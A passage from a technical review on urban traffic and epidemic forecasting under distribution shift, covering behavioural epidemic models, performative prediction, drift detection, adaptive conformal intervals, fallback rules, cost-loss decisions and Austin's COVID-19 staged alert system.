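β₀ is the rate without any response. The three multipliers stand for official restrictions, news coverage and voluntary compliance, and each has the form 1 − ρ·x, where x is the strength of the influence and ρ its greatest possible effect. For example, with the model's default limits of 0.5 for policy and 0.4 for compliance, restrictions at strength 0.8 and compliance at 0.5 give multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8. Without news coverage, transmission is then 48% of its usual rate.

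Wang and colleagues use a small neural network to estimate compliance from recent cases and the strictness of policy. They require that estimated compliance not fall as risk rises, and that it change only gradually from day to day.

SL-BiLEM was tested on a COVID-19 outbreak aboard the cruise ship Diamond Princess (3,711 people over 14 days), a 1978 influenza outbreak in a British boarding school (763 pupils over 14 days) and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district (8,150 people, with 47 observations). None of these tests covered a whole city. The table gives the root mean squared errors, measured in number of cases.

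| Model | Cruise ship | Boarding school | Illinois schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR | 102.2 | 59.7 | 22.5 |
| SEIR, transmission drops at a known policy date | 43.3 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| SEIR, transmission drops above a case threshold | 45.1 | 18.8 | 6.9 |
| TCN (neural network for time series) | 38.3 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| EARTH (neural network with transmission structure) | 52.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SL-BiLEM | 34.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

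The paper's headline improvement of 76% comes from comparing SL-BiLEM with EARTH on the boarding school alone. EARTH is a weak baseline there because its designers built it for several linked regions. The improvement over the TCN is 62% for the school and 11% for the ship. In Illinois, the simple threshold model did slightly better than SL-BiLEM.

In another test, the models were trained on 20 days of mild restrictions before a strict lockdown began. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, from 7.1 to 10.9, while the TCN's rose by 1,142%, from 7.3 to 90.9. The TCN does not explicitly represent policy, so much of this difference may come from SL-BiLEM's information about the lockdown. The SEIR model with a policy date is a fairer comparison, and its error of 21.9 was still twice SL-BiLEM's.

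Hong and colleagues multiply the usual transmission rate by 1 − x, where x is the share of people who keep their distance. That share rises when infections make caution worthwhile and falls when they subside. On hospital data from the first year of COVID-19, their model's error 60 and 90 days ahead was 31 to 56% lower than that of a seasonal SEIR model in Texas, Arizona and California, but no lower in Colorado. The study doesn't compare their model with a forecast that repeats the last observed value, and its SEIR model wrongly predicted a rapid decline in the three states where their model did better.

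Both models infer behaviour from the course of the epidemic, without data on behaviour itself. If reported cases fall because fewer people get tested, SL-BiLEM may attribute the fall to compliance. Researchers also seldom check the forecasts of such models against later data. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, in which 68% of studies fitted their model to data but only 25% compared its forecasts with what happened.

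### Learning from data that past decisions shaped

Successful interventions can distort the data used to train the next model. Suppose that a pattern of early signs is followed by 400 hospital admissions a week if nobody acts, but by 280 if the health department issues a warning. The department issues a warning whenever its model forecasts more than 300. After several winters of warnings, it retrains the model on data from those winters, in which the same signs were followed by 280 admissions. The new model forecasts 280, so the department issues no warning, and 400 people are admitted.

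The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says this underestimates the true risk. The model has learned the effect of the intervention as the natural course of the disease. Retraining on the latest winter alone would bring the forecast back to 400 and restart the cycle. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this cycle, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. No stable model exists then, and retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Pooling equal numbers of winters with and without warnings would give a forecast of 340, which is wrong for both kinds of winter.

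The same thing can happen at a junction. If a predictive controller lengthens the green light at eight every morning and prevents a queue, its records show no queue at that time. A model trained on those records without the signal timings may forecast no queue, and the controller would then remove the extra green time that had prevented one.

Recording each action and giving it to the model as an input allows the model to learn 400 admissions without a warning and 280 with one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines the forecast that a department needs before it decides whether to act:

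E[Y | X, do(D = 0)]

A forecast can estimate the expected outcome Y, given the inputs X, if the decision system D were switched off. This requires some evidence of what happens without the system. If a health department has issued a warning every time the indicators were high, its recent records contain no such evidence for those conditions. It would have to rely on data from winters before the warnings began, when the population's immunity and the dominant strain were different, or from comparable cities that issued no warning.

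## Can a city tell that a model is failing, and what can it fall back on?

A city can detect trouble earliest in a model's inputs, because it has them before it knows the outcome. If this morning's traffic looks unlike anything in the training data, engineers have reason to distrust the forecast immediately. Once the outcome is known, they can measure the error and decide whether to update the model or stop using it for a while.

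### Comparing today's traffic with the training data

Traffic engineers already have a standard measure of how far apart two flows are, the GEH statistic. For a measured flow M and a comparison flow C, both in vehicles per hour, it is

GEH = √[ 2(M − C)² / (M + C) ]

If detectors count 1,200 vehicles an hour on a road that averaged 900 in the training data, the GEH is √(2 × 300² / 2,100), or about 9.3. Engineers usually accept values below 5. On a side street with 120 vehicles an hour instead of 90, the percentage difference is the same but the GEH is only 2.9. The lower value makes sense because small flows vary a lot by chance.

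An hourly total can hide a short surge, and it doesn't show which way vehicles turn. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, therefore count the vehicles making each movement through a junction, such as a left turn from the north, in every five-minute interval. The distance between two traffic patterns is the number of these counts that differ by a GEH of more than 5. A junction with four approaches and three movements from each has 144 counts to compare per hour.

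The test of the measure used 20 simulated scenarios at one junction, each with 4,000 vehicles in an hour but a different mix of movements. It covered two signal controllers, a conventional actuated one, which extends green lights when detectors register vehicles, and FRAP++, which uses reinforcement learning. Each was prepared for one scenario and then run on all 20. Repeating this for every scenario gave 400 runs per controller.

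Travel times rose and throughput fell as the distance grew. Most of the regressions were statistically significant, and the relation was stronger for FRAP++ than for the actuated controller. An earlier measure based on hourly volumes was a much worse predictor of travel times. However, the published results show the strength of the relation only in charts, and the researchers acknowledge that some scenarios fit it poorly. A city can use the measure to see when trouble is more likely, but not to predict how long the delays will be.

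The test has two other weaknesses. Vehicles set off at random times throughout the hour, so no scenario contained a real surge, and the test couldn't show whether five-minute counts help detect one. Some scenarios may also have been difficult for any controller. If most vehicles make the same turn, that pattern is far from the others and slow to clear. Comparing each travel time with that of the controller prepared for the same scenario would separate the effect of distance from the effect of difficulty.

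The threshold of 5 also needs care, because the printed formula uses raw five-minute counts and omits the factor of 2. As a result, a movement with 28 vehicles per interval, the average in this test, would have to reach 80 before the interval counted as different. Converting the counts to hourly rates would make the measure too sensitive, because random arrivals alone would push about 30% of intervals over the threshold. A city would do better to base its threshold on how much its own ordinary weeks differ.

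Comparing inputs cannot reveal every failure. When an unrecorded lane closure causes concept drift, for example, the approaching traffic can still look normal for the time of day, in which case the drift shows up only in the outcomes.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A traffic control room can check a 15-minute forecast against detector readings about 15 minutes after the forecast is made. On a corridor with 20 detectors and a new forecast for each every five minutes, that gives 240 scores an hour. A health department waits weeks to score each forecast, and late reports may then change the score.

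Because admission counts are revised, a good forecast can look bad at first. If the forecast interval is 125 to 165 admissions and the first report gives 115, the department records a miss. If the completed count is 144, that miss becomes a hit. Scoring each forecast on the first report and again a few weeks later provides both an early warning and a correct record.

In both fields, a model starting to do worse than the last-value baseline on the same forecasts is a more useful sign of failure than a rise in its error. A rise in error alone doesn't show that the model has failed, because a difficult day raises the error of every method.

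### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set its prediction intervals. If 90 of the last 100 speed forecasts were within 6 km/h of the outcome, the 90% interval around a forecast of 40 km/h runs from 34 to 46 km/h. The method works with any model, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and distribution shift can make that assumption false.

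Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the intervals after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the share of outcomes that the intervals should miss, and α(t) is the share used to set the current interval. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the size of each correction. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α(t) from 0.1 to 0.055. The next interval must then be wide enough to cover 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. Each hit raises α(t) by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss.

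The table shows what happens if a crash causes three misses in a row.

| Forecast | α(t) | Share of past errors covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Miss |
| 4 to 10 | −0.035 rising to −0.005 | Unlimited interval | Hit |
| 11 | 0.000 | 100% | Hit |

Once α(t) is negative, the method issues an interval that contains every possible value. This correctly indicates that the method can't narrow the forecast, but it doesn't help in setting a traffic signal. This lasts 35 minutes with a forecast every five minutes, and would last seven weeks with weekly influenza forecasts, which could be most of a wave. A smaller γ avoids such swings but makes the method respond more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their own tests, on stock prices.

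They also proved a guarantee that holds however the data change. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (T·γ)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this limit is 19/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes 380 forecasts. A traffic model that issues a forecast every five minutes reaches that number in 32 hours, while weekly influenza forecasts would need almost 15 seasons of 26 weeks. After one season the limit is still 73 percentage points, so the guarantee is practically worthless for a health department that monitors a single series.

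The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any particular moment. The intervals could miss throughout a crash and still meet the guarantee by being too wide all night. Gibbs and Candès (2022) discuss this criticism, which other researchers had raised, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Their revised method runs eight versions with different values of γ side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. On stock data, its coverage stayed close to 90% whether the current α(t) was high or low, which suggests that it wasn't just alternating between intervals that were too narrow and too wide.

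They also tried the revised method on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties. In the four large urban counties they show, coverage stayed close to the 90% target through several waves, while the coverage of uncorrected intervals drifted well away from it. But each plotted value is an average over 200 days, so a few bad weeks at the start of a wave, when a hospital most needs the interval, would barely lower it.

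Averages over places can mislead in the same way. If four-fifths of a city's districts have 95% coverage and the rest have 70%, the average across districts still meets a 90% target. In *CONTINA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast taxi and shared-bike demand and correct the intervals for each district separately, since conditions can change quickly around a new railway station, for example, while staying the same elsewhere. They prove that coverage in the worst-covered district also approaches the target over time, and report valid and shorter intervals on four datasets.

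None of these methods improves the central forecast. A wider interval doesn't help a signal controller that uses only the expected queue, unless the city treats a sudden widening as an alarm.

### Retraining on the latest data

Updating the model can correct the forecast itself. *Machine Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (Torrent-Fontbona, Toribio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on about 50 km of the C-32 motorway south of Barcelona. It sorts past days into typical patterns, uses the weekday and holidays to estimate which pattern today will follow, and usually makes the final forecast with a linear regression on recent readings. Software tracks forecast accuracy and, when it drops, updates only the affected part of the model. The system also adds a pattern when a new kind of day appears and deletes patterns that no longer occur.

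The developers say that an update usually needs as little as two weeks of data from after the change. That is fast enough for a new toll but far too slow for a crash. They publish no accuracy figures for the C-32, so their evidence comes from Oxfordshire and Perth. In both places, the share of forecasts with a GEH below 5 held up when the models were updated but declined over time when they were not, including after the COVID-19 lockdowns. This supports regular retraining, although Aimsun, which reported these results, sells the software and gives no comparison with a last-value baseline.

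Another approach needs less computation because it leaves the trained network unchanged. In *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) put a small network in front of the old model to adjust incoming readings so that the model can handle them. Only the added network, which contains less than 2% of the parameters, needs training. The researchers report that this method had 3 to 6% lower error on average than other ways of updating a model and trained 2 to 46 times as fast. Mistakes are also easy to reverse, because removing the added network restores the original model.

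Being able to reverse an update matters because recent data may be wrong or reflect a temporary event. A model that retrains on a stuck detector's readings will learn to repeat them, so the accuracy check will show an improvement even though the forecasts have become useless. After two weeks of roadworks, a retrained model may treat the diverted traffic as normal and forecast badly when the road reopens.

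A city can reduce both risks by excluding data from detectors whose counts don't match those of their neighbours, and by labelling roadworks and other known events. It can also run the updated model alongside the old one for a few days before relying on it, and keep the old version afterwards.

### Models designed for disruption

In *UniST-Pred*, Wang, Difallah and colleagues (2026) try to build a traffic model that needs no retraining when a road closes. One component analyses recent readings, another learns which road connections matter, and a third sets how much weight each gets. The researchers tested the model on simulated traffic for 7,709 road segments in the San Francisco Bay Area, with all roads open and with six combinations of major bridges and motorways closed. The table gives the root mean squared errors for forecasts of traffic flow five minutes ahead. TSMixer works from past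 readings without a road map, and STEP is a larger graph network.

| | TSMixer | STEP | UniST-Pred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 3.90 | 3.89 | 3.62 |
| Oakland Bay Bridge closed | 3.89 | 3.93 | 3.61 |
| Range over the six closures | 3.87 to 3.89 | 3.90 to 3.95 | 3.58 to 3.61 |

UniST-Pred had the lowest error throughout, but the closures hardly affected any of the models. Its advantage over TSMixer was about 7% whether the Bay Bridge was open or closed. The results show that UniST-Pred is more accurate in this simulation, but they don't show that it is more robust.

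The closures probably had little effect because the data represent traffic after drivers have adjusted to them. In the simulator, drivers revise their plans repeatedly until their travel times settle. The first morning, when thousands of drivers arrive at a closed bridge, would be much harder to forecast. Averaging over 7,709 segments also hides large errors on the few dozen nearest the bridge. A fairer test would report those segments separately for the first hours after a closure.

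### Searching for similar past cases

Another approach, which EpiEvolve also uses for epidemics, is to find earlier situations like the present one and see what followed. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, point out that this can mislead when there is no close match or when the closest matches led to very different outcomes.

Their system, REMIND, makes two forecasts. One adapts what happened after the most similar past cases, and the other relies mainly on current readings. The system combines them as

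p = g · p_memory + (1 − g) · p_current

The weight g lies between 0 and 1. Training encourages it to be high when the past cases closely resemble the present and low when their outcomes disagree.

REMIND's mean absolute error on Californian traffic data was 7% lower than that of the best of eight other probabilistic models, but its lead was under 2% on a score that measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. Lv and colleagues examined the weight g most closely on energy data. Among the cases with the closest matches, g averaged 0.91 when the past outcomes largely agreed and 0.38 when they varied widely. This was the right adjustment, because the memory-based forecast was the better of the two when past outcomes agreed and the worse when they varied.

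Even so, the combined forecast's error was 32% higher when past outcomes varied widely. Searching past cases may therefore be as useful for warning of errors as for forecasting. A control room could trust the next forecast less when the matches are poor or their outcomes conflict, without waiting to see whether the forecast was wrong.

### Reweighting an ensemble

If several models are already running, a city can give more weight to those that have recently forecast well. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, tested this with ten models on three waves of US cases. Their weighting rules come from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to play the slot machine that has paid best and how often to try the others. The table compares two versions of one such rule, EXP3,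 with simpler methods. The figures are averages over 12 combinations of wave, amount of data and forecast horizon.

| Method | WIS | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Settings with a better WIS than the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, random version | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% | 6 of 12 |
| EXP3, deterministic version | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% | 7 of 12 |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% | 7 of 12 |
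| Last value | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% | – |

The random version had a 4% better WIS than equal weights, but its central forecast was slightly worse than repeating the last value. Its WIS was better because its intervals, which were 76% wider than those of equal weights, gave better coverage. When the models had only the latest ten days of data, simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of recent values, had the best WIS in five of six settings.

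Reweighting could work less well in real time, because the study used final figures. While late reports are still arriving, the latest counts are too low, so a reweighting rule might favour whichever model forecasts a decline. The rule also scored models on how well they fit data they had already seen, not on their past forecasts. Equal weights remain a reasonable default for a health department, and widening the forecast intervals is more urgent.

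### What to fall back on

The right fallback depends on what has failed. A fixed signal plan needs no detectors, so it still works when they fail. But it gradually goes out of date as traffic changes, so engineers have to retime it periodically. An actuated controller responds to waiting vehicles, so it is a better choice when the detectors work and only the forecast is wrong. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that actuated controllers also tolerate unfamiliar traffic better than learned ones because engineers tune them for a broad range of conditions.

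Established adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS continuously retime signals using measured traffic. They are a less obvious fallback during a crash, since Taschin and Tonguz cite research that found they respond slowly to irregular events and sometimes perform poorly when roads are full.

The last-value baseline can replace a forecast on a traffic map or a health dashboard. It needs no training and can't drift, but it never predicts a rise, and its intervals can be too narrow, as the 73.9% coverage above shows. A health department that falls back on it during a wave should therefore publish it as the current level, not a prediction, and add scenarios such as continued growth at last week's rate.

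People can use information that no model receives, such as a phone call about a burst water main. But while an operator can manage a few junctions around a crash by hand, they could hardly manage all 487 of Zagreb's signalised junctions at once. Staff also need regular practice, because otherwise they will take over only on the worst days.

### An example of a monitoring rule

The following hypothetical rule specifies in advance when a city stops using a model, who decides, and what has to happen before the city uses it again.

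| | Traffic speeds on one corridor | Weekly influenza admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over the last three five-minute forecasts, the model's average error is at least 10 km/h above the last-value baseline's | Three of the last four outcomes fell outside the 80% intervals, or fewer than 80% of hospitals sent complete data |
| Decision-maker | Control-room shift supervisor, within five minutes; without an answer, the system switches by itself | The health department's chief epidemiologist, within one working day |
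| Fallback | Actuated signals, or the fixed plan if detectors disagree | Latest observed figure plus growth scenarios |
| During fallback | Model runs in the background; no retraining | Same |
| Condition for return | Over a full hour, the model's error is no higher than the baseline's, and the detectors agree | At least four of five outcomes fall inside the intervals, on figures at least two weeks old, and reporting is complete |

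The earlier example of a crash at 15:00 shows how the traffic rule would work. The model, which is the blended forecast, was 45 km/h too high when the crash happened and then 18 km/h too high at each reading until 15:35. The last-value baseline was 45 km/h too high once and then correct. If both were accurate before the crash, their average errors over the last three forecasts are 21 and 15 km/h at 15:05, which are too close to trigger the rule. At 15:10 the averages are 27 and 15 km/h, and the supervisor receives an alert.

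The road clears at 15:40, but the model doesn't meet the condition for returning to use until 16:30, when most of its bad forecasts have dropped out of the one-hour window. Returning requires a longer period of good results than the period of bad results that triggers an alert, because otherwise the signals could switch between the two methods every few minutes, which might disrupt traffic more than using either one.

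The influenza rule is much slower. If the intervals are sound and misses are independent, three or more misses in four weeks happen about 3% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 40%, they happen 48% of the time, so the rule separates good intervals from bad ones fairly well. But three misses take at least three weeks, and admissions growing by 40% a week would reach 2.7 times their starting level in that time. The rule therefore has a second trigger, incomplete reporting, that doesn't depend on outcomes. The epidemiologist could add others, such as sequencing data that show a new variant taking over.

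The thresholds here are guesses, so a city should set its own by running each rule on at least a year of its past records. The traffic threshold is too low if the rule would have sent an alert every afternoon, because supervisors would soon ignore it, and too high if the rule would have missed the year's worst jams. A log of each alert and decision lets the city repeat this check later, and provides evidence if the law requires the city to monitor the system.

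## Do cities make better decisions with these forecasts?

A forecast is useful to a city only if someone acts differently because of it and the new action turns out better on average. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. If a hospital opens extra beds whenever the risk of a surge exceeds 20%, a better model that raises the estimate from 40% to 90% doesn't change its decision.

### The cost-loss rule

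Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule to connect a probability with a decision. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avert. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs p·L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/L

Suppose a surge ward costs $200,000 to open and prevents a $1 million loss if a surge comes. Opening it saves money on average if the probability of a surge is above 20%. If the ward would prevent only half of that loss, $500,000, the threshold rises to 40%.

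The rule works only if the probability is correct, which it isn't when the forecast is overconfident. In the next table, both forecasts have a mean of 170 patients in intensive care, the capacity is 200 beds, and errors are normally distributed.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 200 patients | Decision at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic uncertainty | 40 | 23% | Open the ward |
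| Overconfident | 20 | 7% | Keep it closed |

If the wider forecast is right, keeping the ward closed costs about $227,000 on average, or $27,000 more than opening it. The two forecasts have the same median, so their mean absolute errors would be identical. Overconfidence can also cause needless action when the threshold is high. Suppose a lockdown is worthwhile only if the risk is above 80%, and both forecasts are centered on 230 patients. The risk is then 77% under the wider forecast and 93% under the narrower, overconfident one, so only the narrower forecast would justify a lockdown.

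The same costs show how many false alarms a hospital should tolerate. The table covers 100 occasions, ten of which lead to a surge.

| Policy | Times the ward opens | Surges without a ward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 0 | 10 | $10 million |
| Always open | 100 | 0 | $20 million |
| Follow a forecast that catches 7 surges and gives 10 false alarms | 17 | 3 | $6.4 million |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 10 | 0 | $2 million |

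More than half of this forecast's alarms are false, yet it saves $3.6 million compared with never opening the ward. Each surge it predicts saves $800,000 after the cost of opening the ward, enough to pay for four false alarms.

Real warning systems can produce false alarms at a similar rate. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022) tested whether Google searches could warn of COVID-19 outbreaks in US states. The best single search term, "How long does covid last?", gave early warning of 128 of 202 outbreaks, missed 43 and produced 171 false alarms. Acting on these warnings would be far better than never acting for the surge ward. It would be worse than never acting for a measure that costs half as much as the loss it averts, because each early warning would save only enough to cover one false alarm, and there were more false alarms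 than early warnings.

*A three-state coupled Markov switching model for COVID-19 outbreaks across Quebec* (2023) found false alarms at two hospitals in a real-time evaluation, and concluded that a single false alarm seemed worth accepting for an earlier warning of Omicron. That tradeoff is easier to defend if the hospital responds by calling in extra nurses than if it cancels a month of surgery.

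### Austin's staged alerts

Austin, Texas, is the best-documented example of a city tying its decisions to an epidemic model. It used a COVID-19 alert system from May 2020 to March 2022. The system relied mainly on a mechanistic model, a more complex version of the SIR model fitted to hospital admissions and, for daily forecasts, mobility data. Austin's experience is still relevant to machine-learning forecasts, because a city that buys a neural network also has to choose thresholds, obtain timely data and have the power to act.

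An early version had only two settings, lockdown and relaxed. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) recommended a lockdown whenever the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions passed 80, with the threshold rising to 215 after September 2020. In their simulations, this required an average of 135 days of lockdown and kept patients within the city's 3,240 available beds. An arbitrary trigger of 50 would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

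These results depended heavily on how well vulnerable people could avoid infection. If precautions reduced their risk by 80% instead of 95%, the best triggers fell to 30 and 110, and the lockdowns lasted almost 350 days. The policy also did more to protect hospitals than to prevent deaths. Even with the stronger precautions, the model projected about 2,900 deaths by September 2021.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe the four-stage version in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. Their model divides residents into ten groups by age and risk and sets how fast the disease spreads according to the alert stage. They estimated each stage's effect using Austin's hospital data from February to October 2020.

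| Stage | Average daily admissions | Measures the model assumes | Reduction in transmission | Reproduction number without immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Masks and distancing recommended | 51.3% | 2.29 |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Mask mandate, limits on indoor dining and bars | 60.3% | 1.87 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | Mask mandate, no indoor dining | 69.2% | 1.45 |
| Red | Above 120 | Stay-at-home order | 78.2% | 1.02 |

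Even in the red stage, each infected person would infect slightly more than one other person if nobody were immune. Infections therefore fall only because some residents have already had the disease.

To choose the triggers, the researchers ran 300 simulated epidemics and looked for the thresholds that minimised

E[days in blue + 10 · days in yellow + 100 · days in orange + 1,000 · days in red]

while keeping patients within the 331 intensive-care beds in at least 95% of simulations. Each stage had to last at least two weeks. This method avoids putting a price on an overwhelmed hospital, as the cost-loss rule would require, and limits the probability of one to 5% instead. But the weights still involve a judgement about costs, since they treat a day of red as ten times as harmful as a day of orange.

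Yang and colleagues then tested the triggers on 300 new simulations and compared them with four alternatives.

| Policy | Trigger for red | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 daily admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 90 daily admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 daily admissions | 0 | 20.0% |
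| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38.0% |
| Based on Harvard criteria | 25 daily cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0.0% |

The French rule led to more lockdown and a much higher risk than Austin's. Intensive-care beds fill well after infections have spread, so a rule based on them takes effect late. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* found a similar delay when hospital occupancy was the only trigger. However, the comparison favours Austin's policy because the researchers tuned its triggers in the same simulator they used to compare the policies. If the simulator misjudged how people respond to a stage, those triggers could lose much of their advantage.

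#### What the city did

On 13 May 2020, Austin published its stages as a colour-coded chart of five levels, adding a green Stage 1 below the model's four stages. *APH publishes risk-based guidelines* (Moses, 2020) reports that even in Stage 1, the city urged people at higher risk to avoid gatherings of more than 25. *Austin moves from stage 4 to 3 in Covid-19 risk-based guidelines* (Pagano, 2020) reports that in Stage 3 (yellow), the city advised people at higher risk to avoid non-essential travel, dining and shopping, and advised everyone to avoid gatherings of more than ten.

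The model's red stage assumed a stay-at-home order, but Sullivan (2020), in *Ten Key Moments in Austin's Year With the Coronavirus*, reports that after a legal threat from the Texas attorney general, local officials could only recommend that people stay at home. The City of Austin also described the stages as recommendations for individuals, not rules for businesses. Some orders did accompany the stages. The city required masks and limited gatherings in June 2020, and the state closed bars later that month.

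The law firm Jackson Walker noted in August 2020 that admissions were the city's main indicator, but that officials also monitored how fast cases were doubling and how many patients were in intensive care or on ventilators. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin-Travis County moves back to Stage 4 of risk-based guidelines* reports that officials cited falls in all of these measures when they left Stage 5.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals reduced their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200. The researchers found that the orange and red triggers should be lower, but the city waited until admissions were rising to announce the new triggers because it did not want to undermine public trust. The city entered the red stage on 23 December and opened an overflow site in a convention centre on 9 January. State limits on restaurants and elective surgery began the next day, under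 a separate rule triggered when COVID-19 patients exceeded 15% of hospital patients for seven days.

The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just below the limit of 200. The red stage lasted 48 days, until 9 February, compared with a 90% range of 0 to 16 days under the optimised policy. The lower triggers would lengthen the red stage, and the lack of a stay-at-home order might too, but the results don't separate the two effects.

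#### The daily forecasts

The stages changed with measured admissions, not with forecast admissions. Forecasts served a separate purpose. Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, describe a dashboard that from late May 2020 showed expected hospital demand up to three weeks ahead. Their model calculated the transmission rate as

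β(t) = β(0) · exp(b₁(t)·PC₁(t) + b₂(t)·PC₂(t) + Z(t))

PC₁ and PC₂ summarise eight measures of movement from mobile phones, such as time at home and visits to bars. The numbers b₁ and b₂ change over time because the same trip carries less risk once people wear masks. Z allows for changes that the movement data don't capture.

In a retrospective test, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained the number of intensive-care patients 89.7% of the time at one week ahead and 87.0% at three weeks. The forecasts tended to be too high, particularly at the peaks. The largest errors came shortly after Austin entered its strictest stage, and Fox and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have helped prevent the forecast surge.

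Averaged over the whole period, the median forecasts from Austin's model were about as accurate as those from ARIMA and from a random walk, whose median forecast is the last observed value. The two simple methods did well in stable periods but failed to predict rapid growth and decline. Austin's model was more accurate and precise during surges, when the city had to decide whether to open the convention centre, but this claim is based on only two large waves.

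#### Did the alerts help?

Yang and colleagues report that Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents by 22 March 2021. The rate was 161 for Texas as a whole and between 120 and 162 for the counties around Houston, Dallas and San Antonio. Austin's trauma service area also spent the fewest days under state-ordered restrictions that winter of the 22 in the state.

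These figures are consistent with the system having worked, but they are weak evidence that it did. Residents of these places differ in age, income, health and ability to work from home, all of which affect deaths from COVID-19. The death counts also include the months before the system began. The low number of days under state restrictions mostly reflects Austin having fewer COVID-19 patients in hospital, which the same differences could explain.

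The evaluations also come from people involved in the system. Austin's mayor and a senior city health official co-wrote both papers. In *Design, calibration, and optimization of pandemic alert systems*, Morton (2024) credits the system with preventing overwhelming surges over two years, but he helped design it. A more convincing evaluation would compare Austin with cities that had similar populations and similar epidemics up to May 2020.

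The designers of Austin's staged-alert system themselves found weaknesses in it. In *Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System*, Arslan, Morton and colleagues (2021) retested it after the Delta variant arrived, when the triggers were 5, 15, 30 and 50 daily admissions. In 11 of 300 simulations (3.67%), admissions fell far enough for the city to return to Stage 1, and each time a spike followed that could threaten intensive-care capacity. Lowering the Stage 1 trigger from five to zero removed the spikes. A month later, the UT COVID-19 Modeling Consortium's *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System* (2021) examined adding reported cases as a second condition for moving to a lower stage. Austin replaced the stages with the CDC's community levels in March 2022 (Bencivengo, 2022, *Austin Public Health Introduces New Risk-Based Guidelines to Align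 with CDC Recommendations*).

#### What carries over to learned models

A machine-learning model could have produced the three-week forecasts if it had handled surges better than ARIMA did, but it would have been much less suited to choosing the triggers. Choosing them requires estimating what would happen if the red stage began at 90 admissions instead of 120, and in 2020 Austin had no past examples from which a model could learn this. Hybrid models that combine neural networks with transmission equations might be able to do both, but they would need the same assumptions about how much each stage reduces contact.

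Both kinds of model also need data, which took legal authority to obtain. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* (2023) notes that Austin's system was possible only because local authorities required hospitals to report admissions daily from April 2020. Reports of individual cases arrived by fax, and the city's health official Mark Escott told Texas Standard (2023) that he had typed data into spreadsheets by hand. Hospital admissions also predicted future demand better than case counts did. Fox and colleagues found that admissions had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of intensive-care patients six days later, while the best correlation for case counts was 0.68, five days ahead.

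### Traffic signals and their suppliers' claims

Surtrac, an adaptive traffic signal system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, detects approaching vehicles and divides the green time at each junction in real time. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) reports that its first installation in Pittsburgh cut travel times by 25%, waiting times by over 40% and emissions by 21%. The network later grew to 50 junctions.

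The developers measured these savings themselves in a small pilot, by timing drives through the area under Surtrac and under the previous signal plans. The comparison is reasonable, but the size of the saving depends on how good the previous plans were. If nobody had updated them for years, an engineer with fresh traffic counts might have achieved part of the saving without a new system.

*Impact of Sensing Range on Real-Time Adaptive Control of Signalized Intersections* (2023) shows that an adaptive signal method can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. The study simulated a main road under two adaptive methods and two conventional ones. Both conventional methods responded to detected vehicles, but only one coordinated neighbouring signals. One adaptive method usually beat the uncoordinated signals but always lost to the coordinated ones, and in some traffic conditions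 it had the longest travel times of all four. The other sometimes beat the coordinated signals, but only when it could detect vehicles far enough away.

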